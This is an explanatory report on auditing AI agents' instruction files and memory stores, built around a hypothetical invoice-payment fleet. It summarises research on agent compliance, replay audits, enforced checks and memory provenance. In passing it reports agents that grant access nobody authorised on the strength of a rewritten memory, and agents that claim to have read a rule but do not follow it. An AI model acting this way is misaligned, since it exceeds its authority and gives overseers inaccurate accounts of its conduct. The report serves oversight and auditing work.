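|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 211.3% | 23.9% | 44.0% |
| Generic | 5.3 | 147.9% | 22.3% | 42.6% |
| Informative | 2.2 | 1.4% | 21.7% | 44.0% |

Maintainers with informative comments achieved the same quality as those without, using a third as many instructions. But both groups fell short of the reference prompt, which met 85.6 percent of the requirements. The prompts with informative comments were therefore close to the right length but did not contain the right instructions. The match in length is also partly an effect of averaging. In shorter runs of 15 rounds, only 38.5 percent of these prompts ended at exactly the reference size, while 46 percent were too short or empty and the rest were too long.

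Comments probably helped quality less because the feedback was vague. In one task, the maintainer learned only that some letter appeared the wrong number of times. It guessed that the letter was "e", tried several totals, and eventually required exactly eight, while noting that a response with eight had just failed. An auditor could follow this reasoning and still not know the actual requirement.

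In further tests, almost half of the reduction in prompt size remained when maintainers wrote comments that later sessions never saw, so part of the benefit came from having to state a reason. Replacing the fixed fields with free-form notes removed 99.4 percent of the benefit. An earlier version of the free-form notes recorded what maintainers had done but not how it turned out, and prompts with those notes grew more than prompts with no comments.

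Wrong reasons did more damage than missing ones. Maintainers who read comments from unrelated tasks cut their prompts about as much as those who read the correct comments, but the share of requirements met fell by 5.1 percentage points, apparently because they deleted instructions they needed. In a fleet, a false explanation beside a rule could therefore be worse than none, because it gives someone the confidence to remove the rule.

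More capable models may need comments more. Across three sizes of Claude model, prompts maintained without comments were 67.7 percent too long with the smallest model and 571.9 percent too long with the largest. The tasks were very small, with two or three fixed requirements and feedback in every round. An invoice fleet has many more rules, its suppliers change their habits, and some mistakes are discovered only months later.

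### Reasons reconstructed afterwards

Most organizations already have files full of unexplained instructions. Chakrabarti also tested whether a model could supply the missing reasons by reading a project's history. The trial used 11 real instruction files that maintainers later rewrote and 37 coding tasks from after the rewrites. Claude Opus 5.5 read each project's history up to the commit before the rewrite and wrote a comment for every instruction. Another model then pruned each file twice, once with the comments and once without.

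| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the maintainers' rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned by a model without comments | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by a model with reconstructed comments | 92.4 | 44.2% |

With comments, the model deleted more and the results were better. But they were only 2.1 points better than when the file was left alone, and 11 files are too few to be confident about a difference of that size. Two other models acted as judges and often disagreed about whether an instruction applied to a task. Chakrabarti checked 25 of these disagreements by hand and found that one judge was right 22 times and the other twice.

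A reason reconstructed later may help someone prune an instruction file, but it is weak evidence of why the author added an instruction. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes re-running a decision on its recorded inputs from asking a model to invent a rationale afterward. An organization that uses a model to fill in missing reasons should label each one with the date and the model's name so that auditors don't mistake it for the author's own.

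Even with a full history, finding the original reason for an instruction takes work. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) traced changes in the built-in instructions of four open-source coding agents. The commits often did not contain the exact text that had changed, because software assembles the instructions from pieces of code. The researchers had to use an agent to find the responsible commits before they could read the attached messages and discussions.

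### Why two studies count reasons so differently

Chakrabarti reports that only 0.9 percent of instructions contain a reason, while in Zarzycki's census 26 percent of directives did. Both figures can be right because the two studies measured different things.

Chakrabarti searched for phrases such as "because" and "so that", which would miss the reason in a line like "Use pnpm; npm breaks the lockfile". Zarzycki had models judge the meaning of each statement in context. Chakrabarti's program also split text into single sentences or clauses, while Zarzycki's statements could cover several sentences. "Never edit this folder. The build overwrites it." could therefore count as one directive with a reason under Zarzycki's method, but Chakrabarti's program would find an instruction with no reason phrase. The census was also limited to popular, active projects, which may explain their instructions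 more.

The better estimate of how often a file offers some explanation is 26 percent, though it depends on the models' judgment. The comments in the experiment contained much more than a typical explanation, including the failure behind the instruction and the evidence that would disprove it. Chakrabarti estimates from a hand check that 1.5 percent of instructions state the failure they fix, so reasons as detailed as those in the experiment are rare.

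Files that had ever contained one of Chakrabarti's reason phrases were about a third less likely to be rewritten wholesale at any given commit, after adjustment for size and age. Recorded reasons may have made it easier to remove rules one at a time, or careful maintainers may both explain their rules and avoid drastic rewrites.

### What a recorded reason costs and buys

A person who has just fixed a problem can write down the reason with little effort. For agents, comments measurably increase token use. In a version of the experiment based on real users' requests, a maintainer with comments used 4,700 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per round, against 2,400 without. The extra tokens are needed only when someone edits the prompt, provided that the agents doing the work don't load the comments. Showing the comments to those agents as well made prompts longer without clearly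 improving quality.

The comments that Claude Code strips from CLAUDE.md already allow this separation. According to Anthropic, an agent can still read them if it opens the file directly, as it would to edit it. The company's `/doctor` check also preserves the rationale when it proposes cuts to project files. Other tools may move the rationale elsewhere. SkillReducer classes explanations as background and puts them in separate files that agents load only when needed, so an auditor has to collect those files too.

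Reasons can also be recorded in version control. *Lore* (2026) proposes adding labeled fields to commit messages, including the constraints behind a decision and the alternatives the author rejected. Maintainers can search these fields with standard commands, and a later rewrite of the file does not remove them from the history. But a maintainer who reads only the current file will not see them.

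For the Norvik Paper note, a useful comment might read:

> This instruction was added on 12 March after invoice 2207 arrived without an order number. Matching by amount failed because two open orders had the same total. It should be deleted if Norvik starts printing order numbers.

An auditor could look up invoice 2207, confirm that two orders had the same total, and check Norvik's recent invoices. The engineer who maintains the store would know when to delete the note. If an agent wrote the comment, the explanation would be a guess until someone checked it against the invoice.

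Recorded failures are a poor guide to whether a rule that prevents rare disasters is still needed. If the €5,000 approval limit works, years may pass without a large fraudulent payment, and a maintainer could conclude that the rule is unnecessary. Chakrabarti advises organizations to keep a person involved in deletions and to exclude safety-relevant instructions from automatic pruning. To follow that advice, a company has to mark such rules when it writes them, while someone still knows what they are for.

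## Experiments on whether written instructions predict behaviour

An instruction file shows an auditor what someone wanted the agents to do. To find out whether the agents do it, someone has to watch them work with and without the instruction. Researchers have run such experiments since early 2026, mostly on coding agents, and the results look contradictory. Instruction files made agents more expensive in one study and faster in another. In a third, random rules helped about as much as carefully chosen ones.

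### Task success, cost and time

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder, each in its developer's own coding agent. The tests used 300 tasks from popular Python projects that had no instruction files, and 138 from lesser-known projects that did. The agents tried every task without an instruction file and with one that an agent had generated. For the 138 tasks, they also tried using the file that the project's developers had written. Automated tests checked whether the code worked.

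For *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's Codex on 124 small changes from ten projects, with and without the project's AGENTS.md file. They measured time and tokens but not correctness, though they inspected 50 tasks to check that the agent had made a real attempt.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three projects. Each agent tried each task three times with no context file, three times with the full file in its prompt, and three times with reference pages it could open when needed.

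| Experiment | Tasks solved with the file | Cost or time with the file |
|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues, generated files | 0.5% and 2% fewer in the two sets of tasks | 20% and 23% higher cost |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, developers' files | 2.4% more | Up to 19% higher cost |
| Lulla and colleagues | Not measured | Median time 28.6% shorter, median output tokens 16.6% lower |
| Khatri, Claude Code | 55.6%, against 53.3% without | No clear change |
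| Khatri, Codex | 56.9%, against 58.8% without | No clear change |

None of the differences in success is large enough to rule out chance. Khatri's result is the weaker evidence because the study was small. Khatri calculates that it would have missed even a 30-point effect 43 percent of the time, and that detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

The disagreement about cost is harder to resolve. Khatri suggests that the two earlier studies differ because they used different agents, each with its own pattern of easy and hard tasks. But Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex, with a close relative of the model that Lulla and colleagues used, and its costs rose. The tasks and measures may matter more. Lulla and colleagues chose changes of at most 100 lines and reported time and tokens, not monetary cost. Their median run used 1.3 percent more total tokens with the file, but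 the average fell by 10 percent because a few very long runs became shorter.

Khatri also looked at attempts that narrowly failed and found none that a missing fact could explain. In one, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure instead. An instruction file about the project's conventions would not have fixed that.

### Whether agents do what the file says

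Agents can follow an instruction file closely without solving more tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Part of that gap may exist because the projects that mention uv are the ones that use it. But on the same tasks, agents used project-specific tools more often with the file than without it. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the higher cost.

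In Khatri's study, one project's file included a warning that the full test suite took over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt with the warning and 3.7 times without it. The comparison covers only four tasks, but it illustrates how a file can change an agent's working habits without changing its success rate.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) measured how often agents followed a written instruction in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. A configuration file told agents to start every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the file, no agent wrote the comment in any of 1,669 functions. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in roughly 60 to 68 percent of functions in the main comparisons, and about two-thirds of sessions contained at least one omission. The instruction caused the behavior, but an auditor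 who assumed full compliance would have been wrong about roughly a third of the functions.

McMillan varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the rule, the number of files, and whether a second file contradicted the rule. None of these made a detectable difference. Compliance was 63.7 percent without the contradiction and 64.1 percent with it. The study could not rule out effects below about 6 points for the rule's position or the number of files.

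The task mattered much more. Agents complied in 71 percent of functions when they built an analytics page and 45 percent when they reorganized an existing sidebar. Compliance tended to fall over a session, with the odds dropping by an average of 5.6 percent for each function written. At that rate, an agent that started at 80 percent would be down to about 63 percent by its sixteenth function. The decline was uneven and differed between tasks. McMillan noticed it during the analysis and had not set out to test for it. An invoice agent that handles a long queue in one session might show a similar decline. A company could check by comparing compliance on the first and last invoices of each session.

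Agents explicitly acknowledged the instruction in about a tenth of the sessions, and in those sessions they still omitted the comment from 28 percent of functions. An agent's statement that it has read a rule is therefore weak evidence that the agent will follow it.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents performed, not whether they obeyed the rules. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) reports their finding that randomly selected rules performed about as well as rules chosen by people, and that only explicit prohibitions improved performance on their own. If an unrelated rule helps as much as a relevant one, better performance does not show that agents followed the rules.

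These findings can all be true because task success, cost and compliance with instructions are separate outcomes. A rule about which package tool to use can change what an agent does in every run without helping it fix more bugs, and a rule that requires more tests can make runs more expensive. An auditor who reads an instruction file can therefore make a fair guess about specific actions that the model would not take by default, but not about the quality of the work.

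Compliance also varies widely between rules. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites experiments by Xu and Wu in which two coding agents followed an outdated file in about 90 percent of their choices. Outside coding, *ICLWorld* (2026) tested agents on games and other computer tasks. In the number puzzle 2048, models succeeded far more often with a rule to maximize the score than with a rule to keep the largest tile in a corner. Players commonly try to maximize the score anyway, so high compliance with that kind of rule is weak evidence that agents read it.

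An agent does not always receive the text that an auditor finds on disk. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that some rules load only when the agent works on a matching file. If a file that loads on demand is too long, the agent gets only the beginning and a note to read the rest.

### What one revision changes

The experiments above mostly compare having a file with having none, but organizations more often add or delete a line. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied real revisions of skills from public projects. They selected rules that maintainers had added, and for each rule they wrote requests where it mattered but wasn't mentioned. Then they gave models these requests with either the old or the new version of the skill.

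In single answers, 16 open models did what the rule required 25 percent of the time with the old version of the skill and 66 percent of the time with the new one. Nearly all of the gain came from rules that named a command or file the old version had not mentioned. When the old version already contained the name, compliance rose by only 8 percentage points. Deleting a rule lowered compliance by 27 to 33 points.

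The effects were smaller when agents carried out whole tasks. Across 80 tasks and four agents, the share of runs with the required action rose by an average of 23 percentage points. Human judges who did not know which version an agent had used assessed three agents, and the share of results they judged correct rose by 10 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the increase was 6 points, which could be due to chance.

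Even these figures overstate the effect on ordinary work, because every test request needed the rule. Wang and colleagues estimate that only a quarter of later changes in the relevant parts of a project needed it. If the rule has no effect on the other changes, it would increase the rate of the required action by an average of about 6 percentage points instead of 23.

Revising the skill had no detectable effect on the number of tokens used in a whole task, but loading the skill's text at all raised that number by 50 percent on average. When agents had to decide for themselves whether to open the skill, about half of the increase in how often they took the required action remained. Two of the agents opened it in almost 90 percent of runs, but their software shortened long outputs, so about three in ten reads did not display the new rule. When the rule was displayed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted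 on it in 88 percent of runs and Qwen 3.5-27B in 61 percent. An auditor who sees in a trace that an agent opened a skill should therefore check which lines the agent received.

In a fifth of the combinations of rule and model, adding the rule made the prompt longer but did not detectably change compliance. This happened in at least half of the models for 55 rules. The models already did what 27 of those rules required, and they ignored the other 28 whether or not the skill contained them. Removing either type of rule in an ablation would produce no change, so an auditor also has to check how often agents comply.

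All of these rules named a specific command, file or other identifier that a program could look for in the answer. Only 17 percent of the candidate rules passed the researchers' filter, and prohibitions and conditional rules were underrepresented. Many office rules are conditional, such as "send an invoice to an approver if it exceeds a limit", so the results may not hold for them.

### When practice changes but the files do not

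The software around a model, often called a harness, supplies its tools, adds text to its prompt and controls how much of each result it can see. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, with the same model throughout. Each release was run twice on 50 tasks.

The success rate varied between 23 and 39 percent, with no significant upward trend. Average token use per task rose by more than 70 percent, from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones. The newer releases had longer built-in prompts, and the model took more turns to finish.

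Some of the changes were sudden. One release came out a day after its predecessor and used 52 percent more tokens, while its success rate stayed at 26 percent. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the software presented results to the model. Another release used 131 percent more tokens and its success rate rose from 26 to 33 percent, though 100 runs per release are too few to confirm a gain of that size. Both releases passed all the project's automated checks, which tested whether the code worked but not how the agent behaved.

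Qwen Code averaged ten releases a week, and most coding agents update themselves or press users to update. An auditor who compares this month's traces with last month's could easily attribute a change in behaviour to a prompt edit when a software update caused it. To avoid this, a company should record the software version with every run.

Changing the model can also change how agents respond to the same text. In McMillan's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 67.7 percent of functions and Claude Opus 4.6 in 54.9 percent, with the same instruction file and software version. A company that switched to Opus, the more capable model, for better code could have lost almost 13 percentage points of compliance without editing a file. Opus 4.7 complied in 82 percent, but it required a newer version of Claude Code with different settings, so the increase may not be due to the model. With the file present,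 Opus 4.7 also responded to 18 percent of the requests without writing any code, mostly with a question.

Wang and colleagues compared successive models from the same family. With the same revised skills, Qwen 2.5-7B followed the added rule in 65 percent of single answers and its successor, Qwen 3-8B, in 72 percent. Older and newer models gained about equally from having a rule added, so an upgrade does not necessarily make written rules more or less useful. But these are averages over hundreds of rules, so they don't show whether a particular rule, such as a company's approval limit, still works after an upgrade.

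### Auditing by replay

A company can answer that with a behavioral audit, which replays fixed tasks and compares what agents do under different instructions. For the invoice fleet, it could work like this:

1. Make a test copy of the fleet with the same model, software, prompt, memory and tools, connected to a dummy payment system.
2. Collect past invoices to which the rule applies, along with some to which it does not.
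3. Run them with the current prompt, then again with one instruction removed or changed.
4. Score what the agent did, such as whether it requested approval, and not what it said it would do.
5. Compare the two versions invoice by invoice, over repeated runs.

The choice of invoices matters because agents might send some large bills to a person even without the rule. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), a benchmark for long-running assistants, addresses this by using only rules that a helpful agent would probably break if it did not know them. Its designers run one agent with the correct answer and another without the rule to confirm that the test can distinguish them.

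Changing a rule can reveal more than removing it. The company could lower the approval limit from €5,000 to €3,000 and replay invoices for €4,000. If agents now send them for approval, they are following the number in the prompt. Invoices for €1,000 should go through as before, and any change in how agents handle them would be a side effect. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) uses a similar design for customer support. It has agents handle the same tickets again after each policy change, and separates tickets under changed rules from those under unchanged ones.

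The same method can test a new model or software release. Suppose that agents currently send 95 percent of invoices above €5,000 to an approver, and the company wants to know whether a new model would lower this to 85 percent. With 200 such invoices a month, unapproved payments would rise from 10 to 30. The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives the number of runs needed for each model:

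n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.15)]² ÷ (0.95 − 0.85)²

n = (0.832 + 0.351)² ÷ 0.01 ≈ 140

Here 0.90 is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The company therefore needs about 280 runs in total. With only 50 runs per model, it would detect the fall roughly one time in three. Smaller changes take many more runs:

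| Fall in compliance | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|
| 95% to 75% | About 50 |
| 95% to 85% | About 140 |
| 95% to 90% | About 435 |

The formula assumes the runs are independent. Testing both models on the same invoices usually makes the comparison more precise, because differences between invoices cancel out. But running 14 invoices ten times each is a poor substitute for running 140 different ones, because repeats add no new kinds of invoice.

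False alarms add up when a company audits a whole prompt. If it tests the removal of each of 39 instructions, and each test has a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, about two harmless removals will appear to matter. The company should therefore repeat any surprising result.

Traces can shorten the work if they hold enough detail. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* includes a method for replaying a run from a changed step. An auditor could keep the run up to the point where an agent retrieved the Norvik note, change the note, and let the agent continue.

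### Turning instructions into automatic checks

Software can enforce some rules without relying on the agent to obey them. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a program that turns an instruction file into automatic checks. The program splits the file into separate rules, uses a language model to rewrite each rule so that it makes sense on its own, and generates a check for each one. A rule such as "NEVER use `npm run compile`" becomes a filter that blocks the command and returns an explanation to the agent.

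Sharma tested agents running GPT-5.2 on 300 tasks from 12 Python projects, using instruction files that a language model had written from the projects' existing documents and settings. When the agents had only the written instructions, 67.0 percent of their final changes broke no rule. When they also received feedback from the checks, this rose to 88.3 percent, and the share of tasks solved rose from 53.0 to 57.3 percent. When another language model reviewed the work in place of the checks, the share of changes that broke no rule fell to 50.3 percent.

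The compliance figures favor ContextCov because the same checks that guided its agents also scored them. Those checks are sometimes wrong: human reviewers examined 384 of the violations flagged in existing code and confirmed 83 percent. ContextCov also turns vague rules into strict checks, so "Use pnpm" blocks three other package managers throughout the project, even if the author didn't intend that. However, an auditor can read the check to see exactly what it enforces.

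Whether a check can stop the agent also matters. In *EviACT* (2026), a study of automatic program repair, agents solved 72.7 percent of 300 tasks when they received the results of checks as advice, and 81.0 percent when failing the same checks prevented them from continuing.

Of the 788 checks that ContextCov generated, 93 needed a language model to judge whether the code respected a design principle, for example that one component should not use another's stored data. Sharma lets these checks issue only warnings, because the model may be wrong. Other instructions are too vague for any check until someone defines their terms. The invoice fleet's rules would range from easy to impossible:

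| Instruction | Possible check | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Send invoices above €5,000 to an approver. | The payment tool rejects larger payments without an approval number. | A supplier splits an €8,000 bill into two. |
| Match Norvik's invoices by delivery date. | The tool requires a delivery from Norvik on that date. | Two deliveries arrived on the same day, and the agent chose the wrong one. |
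| Query anything unusual. | None, unless the company lists what counts as unusual. | Anything that is not on the list. |

Enforcing a rule can make it much easier to audit, as the approval limit shows. While the limit is only in the prompt, the company needs hundreds of runs to estimate how often agents follow it. Once the payment tool enforces it, an auditor can read the setting, attempt a payment of €5,001 without approval, and look for any other way agents could pay.

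## Tracing an agent's memory back to its source

A payment tool can enforce the €5,000 limit because a person chose the figure. But agents write most of the notes in a memory store, and later sessions act on those notes without having seen the events behind them. To judge a note, an auditor has to find the task in which an agent learned it, which is often impossible, especially after software has merged several notes into one.

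### The life of a memory entry

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey 71 works in *From Agent Traces to Trust* and list what a traceable entry should carry: the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote it, the supporting evidence, how the agent transformed that evidence, its confidence, and any later changes. They also want memory stores to keep observations separate from inferences. For example, "Invoice 2207 had no order number" is an observation, while "Norvik Paper leaves out order numbers" is an inference from it.

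An entry can lose its history at every stage of its life.

1. **Writing.** An agent finishes a task and saves a short note. The note may not point to the trace of that task, or may cite only part of the evidence. There may be no person to ask either. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 entries from real memory stores, 96 percent of which the software had created without the user's authorization.
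2. **Merging.** A model combines similar notes or summarizes a long history. The new text may not list its sources, and the software may delete the originals.
3. **Retrieval.** A later session searches the store and loads some entries into its prompt. Unless the log records which entries came back, nobody can tell later what the agent had read.
4. **Action.** The agent pays an invoice. A log can show that the entry was in the prompt, but it takes an ablation to show that the payment depended on it.
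5. **Revision or expiry.** An agent corrects the entry, or the software deletes it. A correction usually changes only that entry, and Ding and colleagues found that systems rarely re-examine the summaries and skills derived from the old version.

Ding and colleagues argue that every action an agent takes should be linked to the memory entries it relied on, so that an organization that discovers a bad entry can find the decisions it affected. Of the 435 works they classified, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, 88 with auditing its use, and only 27 with any way to undo its effects. Wang and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they rated seven well-known memory systems. All seven had at least partial support for tracing how entries are written and retrieved, but none had full support for handling conflicts between entries or for checking them against evidence.

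### Three episodes and one false rule

Suppose three agents in the invoice fleet each save a note after handling an invoice with no visible order number.

| Date | What happened | The agent's note |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Norvik Paper's invoice 2207 had no order number. Two open orders had the same total, so the agent matched the invoice by delivery date and paid it. | Norvik leaves out order numbers. Match by delivery date. |
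| 9 April | A bad scan cut off the order number on Halden Print's invoice. The agent asked Halden for the number and then paid. | Halden's order number was missing. Got it from the supplier. |
| 22 May | Ostra Cleaning billed for a monthly service that has no purchase orders. A manager approved the payment. | Ostra has no order number. Manager approved May. |

On 1 June, a model tidies the store and replaces the three notes with one: "Small suppliers often leave out order numbers. Match their invoices by delivery date and pay."

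None of the episodes supports this rule. Only the first involved a delivery date, and it concerned a single supplier. Halden had printed its order number. Ostra delivers no goods, so it has no delivery date to match, and a person approved its payment. None of the notes records the size of the suppliers. An agent that follows the new rule will skip both the question to the supplier and the manager's approval.

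If the new entry lists its sources and the company still has them, an auditor can find the error in minutes. If the store has deleted the sources, the auditor learns only that three notes once existed. If the entry contains only "seen three times", the false rule looks better supported than any of the true notes it replaced.

### What merging does to memory

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that models often group episodes that do not belong together and drop the conditions under which a lesson applied. If all the episodes are nearly alike, the lesson may fit only those cases.

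In the clearest test, GPT-5.4 began with 19 visual puzzles it could solve without any memory. It then went through them with the correct solutions supplied, updating a set of written lessons after each one. When it tried the same puzzles again using these lessons, its accuracy fell from 100 to 54 percent. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent when it instead wrote the lessons from all the puzzles in one pass. Both versions drew on the same correct solutions, so the repeated rewriting must have caused the drop.

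In a related experiment, the agents could keep original episodes or merge them. They mostly kept the originals, and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to merge in every round. The tasks were puzzles, which are very different from office work, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no store can keep every episode in use forever. But auditors also need the originals, so in this case keeping them helps with both accuracy and auditing.

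Ordinary programming errors can also destroy the record of where a memory came from. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that IBM uses in its products. After each task, a model writes one to three short lessons, and the system later merges similar lessons into guidelines. In one test, 290 lessons became 191 guidelines, each with a count of the lessons merged into it. An early version of the software rebuilt every merged guideline from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped any others, including that count. The team now checks that the counts still add up to the original number of lessons. This catches missing lessons, but not lessons counted under the wrong guideline.

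A high count of supporting lessons can also mislead. One guideline with many supporting lessons told agents to keep requesting pages of results until a page held fewer items than the page limit. An agent assumed the limit was 20, but the default was 5. It received a full page of five items, concluded it had reached the end, and missed the rest. Engineers had to correct the guideline by hand. The count measured how often agents had reached the same conclusion, and they could all have overlooked the same thing.

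Of the 191 guidelines, 144 came from a single lesson. With the full set, the share of tasks that agents completed was 9.5 percentage points higher than with no memory. When the team had a model compress everything into 12 rules, the gain was only 2.9 points. The short list was easier to read, but it left out the unusual cases that made the memory useful.

Merging can also change how certain a claim sounds. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes memory software that rewrites a casual, hedged remark as a confident, dated statement. In a test of access control, an agent relied on such a statement to grant access that nobody had authorized. In a fleet of agents that handles invoices, "I think Norvik may be changing banks" could become "Norvik changed banks on 4 May", and an auditor who read only the second version would have no reason to doubt it.

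### How often stored memories lack support

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, measured how often models save claims that their source material does not support. Their method, DERIVAUDIT, checks whether the information available when a model wrote a memory justifies every claim in it. They applied it to 400 unedited memories from two public collections of long conversations, LoCoMo and HaluMem-Medium.

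1. Split the memory into everything that must be true for it to hold. For example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" requires evidence of the move, of the job, and that the job was the reason.
2. Have two separate instances of a model judge each part against the passages that the memory cites. Another instance settles disagreements.
3. Repeat the judgment with up to 12 more passages from earlier in the conversation, found by keyword search.
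4. Give a second model the same memories and have it decide which to admit to the store. Count the good memories it rejects and the bad ones it lets in.

| | LoCoMo | HaluMem-Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Memories whose citations gave too little support | 42.5% | 51.0% |
| Share of these that the wider history did support | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| All memories supported by the wider history | 79.5% | 77.0% |

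Between 17 and 21 percent of the memories still had too little support after the wider search. The search may have missed some evidence, so a few of these could be valid. Human reviewers agreed with 96 percent of the models' labels in a sample they checked.

An auditor who checked only citations would therefore reject many good memories and accept some bad ones. In one conversation, Tim was learning the violin and had been playing the piano for about four months, but the stored memory recorded that he had been learning the violin for about four months. That memory passed the check against its own citations and failed only when the judges saw more of the conversation.

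Liu and Zhao ran the admission test on the 391 memories with a clear label, of which 313 were supported and 78 were not. The following counts are calculated from the rates they report for models that had the wider history and a list of the parts to check.

| Model checking the memories | Unsupported memories admitted | Supported memories rejected | Unsupported share of the resulting store |
|---|---|---|---|
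| No check | 78 | 0 | 20% |
| Llama | 69 | 8 | 18% |
| Qwen | 60 | 29 | 17% |
| Gemma | 46 | 19 | 14% |

Even the best of the three models admitted 59 percent of the unsupported memories. The wider history mainly helped keep good memories that had poor citations. Gemma kept 58 percent of these with only the citations and 96 percent with more of the conversation. But without the list of parts, the wider history also made Gemma and Llama admit more unsupported memories.

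A longer history contains more facts that seem to fit together. In a controlled test, Qwen accepted 88 percent of false memories when the evidence included plausible, related facts, and 10 percent when irrelevant text of the same length replaced those facts. The same effect would make the June rule about small suppliers more likely to be accepted, since all three episodes did involve a missing order number.

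Checking each part of a memory separately took 2.2 times as many model calls and tokens as one overall judgment, and did not reliably work better. Qwen caught 29 percent of the unsupported relations in a set of test cases when it checked the parts separately, compared with 61 percent when it made one overall judgment. Gemma caught slightly more with separate checks, but rejected more valid memories that relied on several passages. When the researchers added four true statements to each list of checks, Gemma's acceptance of valid memories fell from 93 to 3 percent, even though every item on the lists was true.

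Memories also changed as models rewrote them. With Gemma, 8 percent of memories had the wrong timing when first written, and 70 percent did by the fourth round of rewriting. With Qwen, the figure rose from 7 to 91 percent. The set of memories differed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase.

The study used conversations about people's lives. A fleet that pays invoices would have some notes that are easier to check, because software can compare a date or an amount with the accounting system without using a model. But a note about why a supplier's invoices are unusual is much like the memories in this study, and a company should not expect a model to filter out bad notes of this kind.

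### Derivation graphs and append-only logs

A derivation graph links each entry to the entries and documents it came from. *MAP-Graph* (2026) describes a shared memory for several agents in which every record has a `derived_from` field. When an agent writes a note, the note inherits the identifiers of the memories the agent had retrieved and the sources the agent could see. An auditor could use such a graph to trace the June rule back to the three notes and then to the invoices.

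The company can also use the graph to trace forward from a source. If the owner of Ostra Cleaning asks the company to erase personal data, the graph shows which summaries drew on the Ostra note. Without it, the company might delete the note but miss what Ding and colleagues call derived copies, which can remain in summaries, search indexes and saved prompts.

A link shows that one text contributed to another, not that it supports the other. Wang and colleagues therefore treat derivation and support as separate relations. The June rule can be traced completely to three real notes, but it has no support. *Remembering Through Change* (2026) includes a mathematical proof that its graph returns exactly the sources recorded for a memory, provided each statement cites a source and the archive still holds that source. The proof does not cover whether the memory is true.

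The links between a memory entry and its sources vary in reliability, because software cannot observe whether a note that an agent opened influenced what it wrote next. If a new entry lists everything the agent could see as a source, it may list 20 sources when only one mattered. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) weights each link by how strongly the source influenced the entry. The weight can come from another model's estimate, which may be wrong.

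Small errors then add up over a chain of summaries. In one of their simulations, the first link had a weight of 0.90 and each later link had 70 percent of the weight before it:

0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31, 0.22

A system that ignored links below 0.30 would follow this chain for four steps and lose it at the fifth. A lower threshold would keep the chain but also bring in more sources that had little influence.

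An append-only log can reveal tampering. The software adds a line for each change and never overwrites an earlier one. In the design by Ouyang and Hou, the writer of each entry signs it with a cryptographic key. The log stores a hash of each entry, a short code computed from its contents, and combines all the hashes into one. If anyone alters an old entry, the combined hash no longer matches. An auditor who wrote down the combined hash in March can test in June whether the March entries are intact.

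The signature proves which agent or user wrote the entry, but not what the writer relied on. An honest agent will still sign a false summary if it believes the summary is true. The log also can't show events that nobody recorded.

Ouyang and Hou designed their system to stop outside attackers, so they assume the organization running the agents is honest and give it the keys. An organization that controls the keys and the only copy of the combined hash could rebuild the whole log with different contents. Auditing that organization therefore requires someone outside it to hold a copy of the hash. Wang and colleagues found that descriptions of existing tracing systems did not report protection against tampering, so an auditor usually has to trust whoever keeps the trace.

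A log that nobody can alter may also conflict with a duty to erase personal data, as Ding and colleagues point out. Keeping only hashes in the log reduces the conflict, because the text is stored elsewhere and the organization can delete it. Once the text is deleted, though, the auditor can no longer read it.

### GitHub Copilot's memory

Several of GitHub's coding agents share Copilot Memory, in which each entry has a subject, a fact, citations to specific lines of code, and a reason. In GitHub's example, an agent notices the same version number in three files and records that the three must always match. It cites the line in each file and explains that a mismatch could cause failures or subtle bugs.

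When an agent checks a fact against its cited lines and they contradict it, the agent should save a corrected entry. If the lines support the fact and the entry is useful, the agent should save it again, which renews its date. GitHub considered a separate service to clean up the whole store but expected it to be complex and costly. Checking a citation takes a few quick reads, and tests showed no significant delay.

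The check depends on an instruction in the agent's prompt, so an agent could skip it. To test it, GitHub planted false facts with citations to irrelevant or nonexistent lines. GitHub reports that agents consistently noticed the contradictions and corrected the entries, but it does not give the number of cases. A harder test would cite relevant lines that almost support a false fact, like the passages about Tim's violin.

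Even the version-number example goes beyond its evidence. The three lines show that the numbers match, but not that they have to. The agent inferred that requirement and wrote the reason for it. An auditor can check in seconds that the numbers match, but would have to ask a developer whether a match is required.

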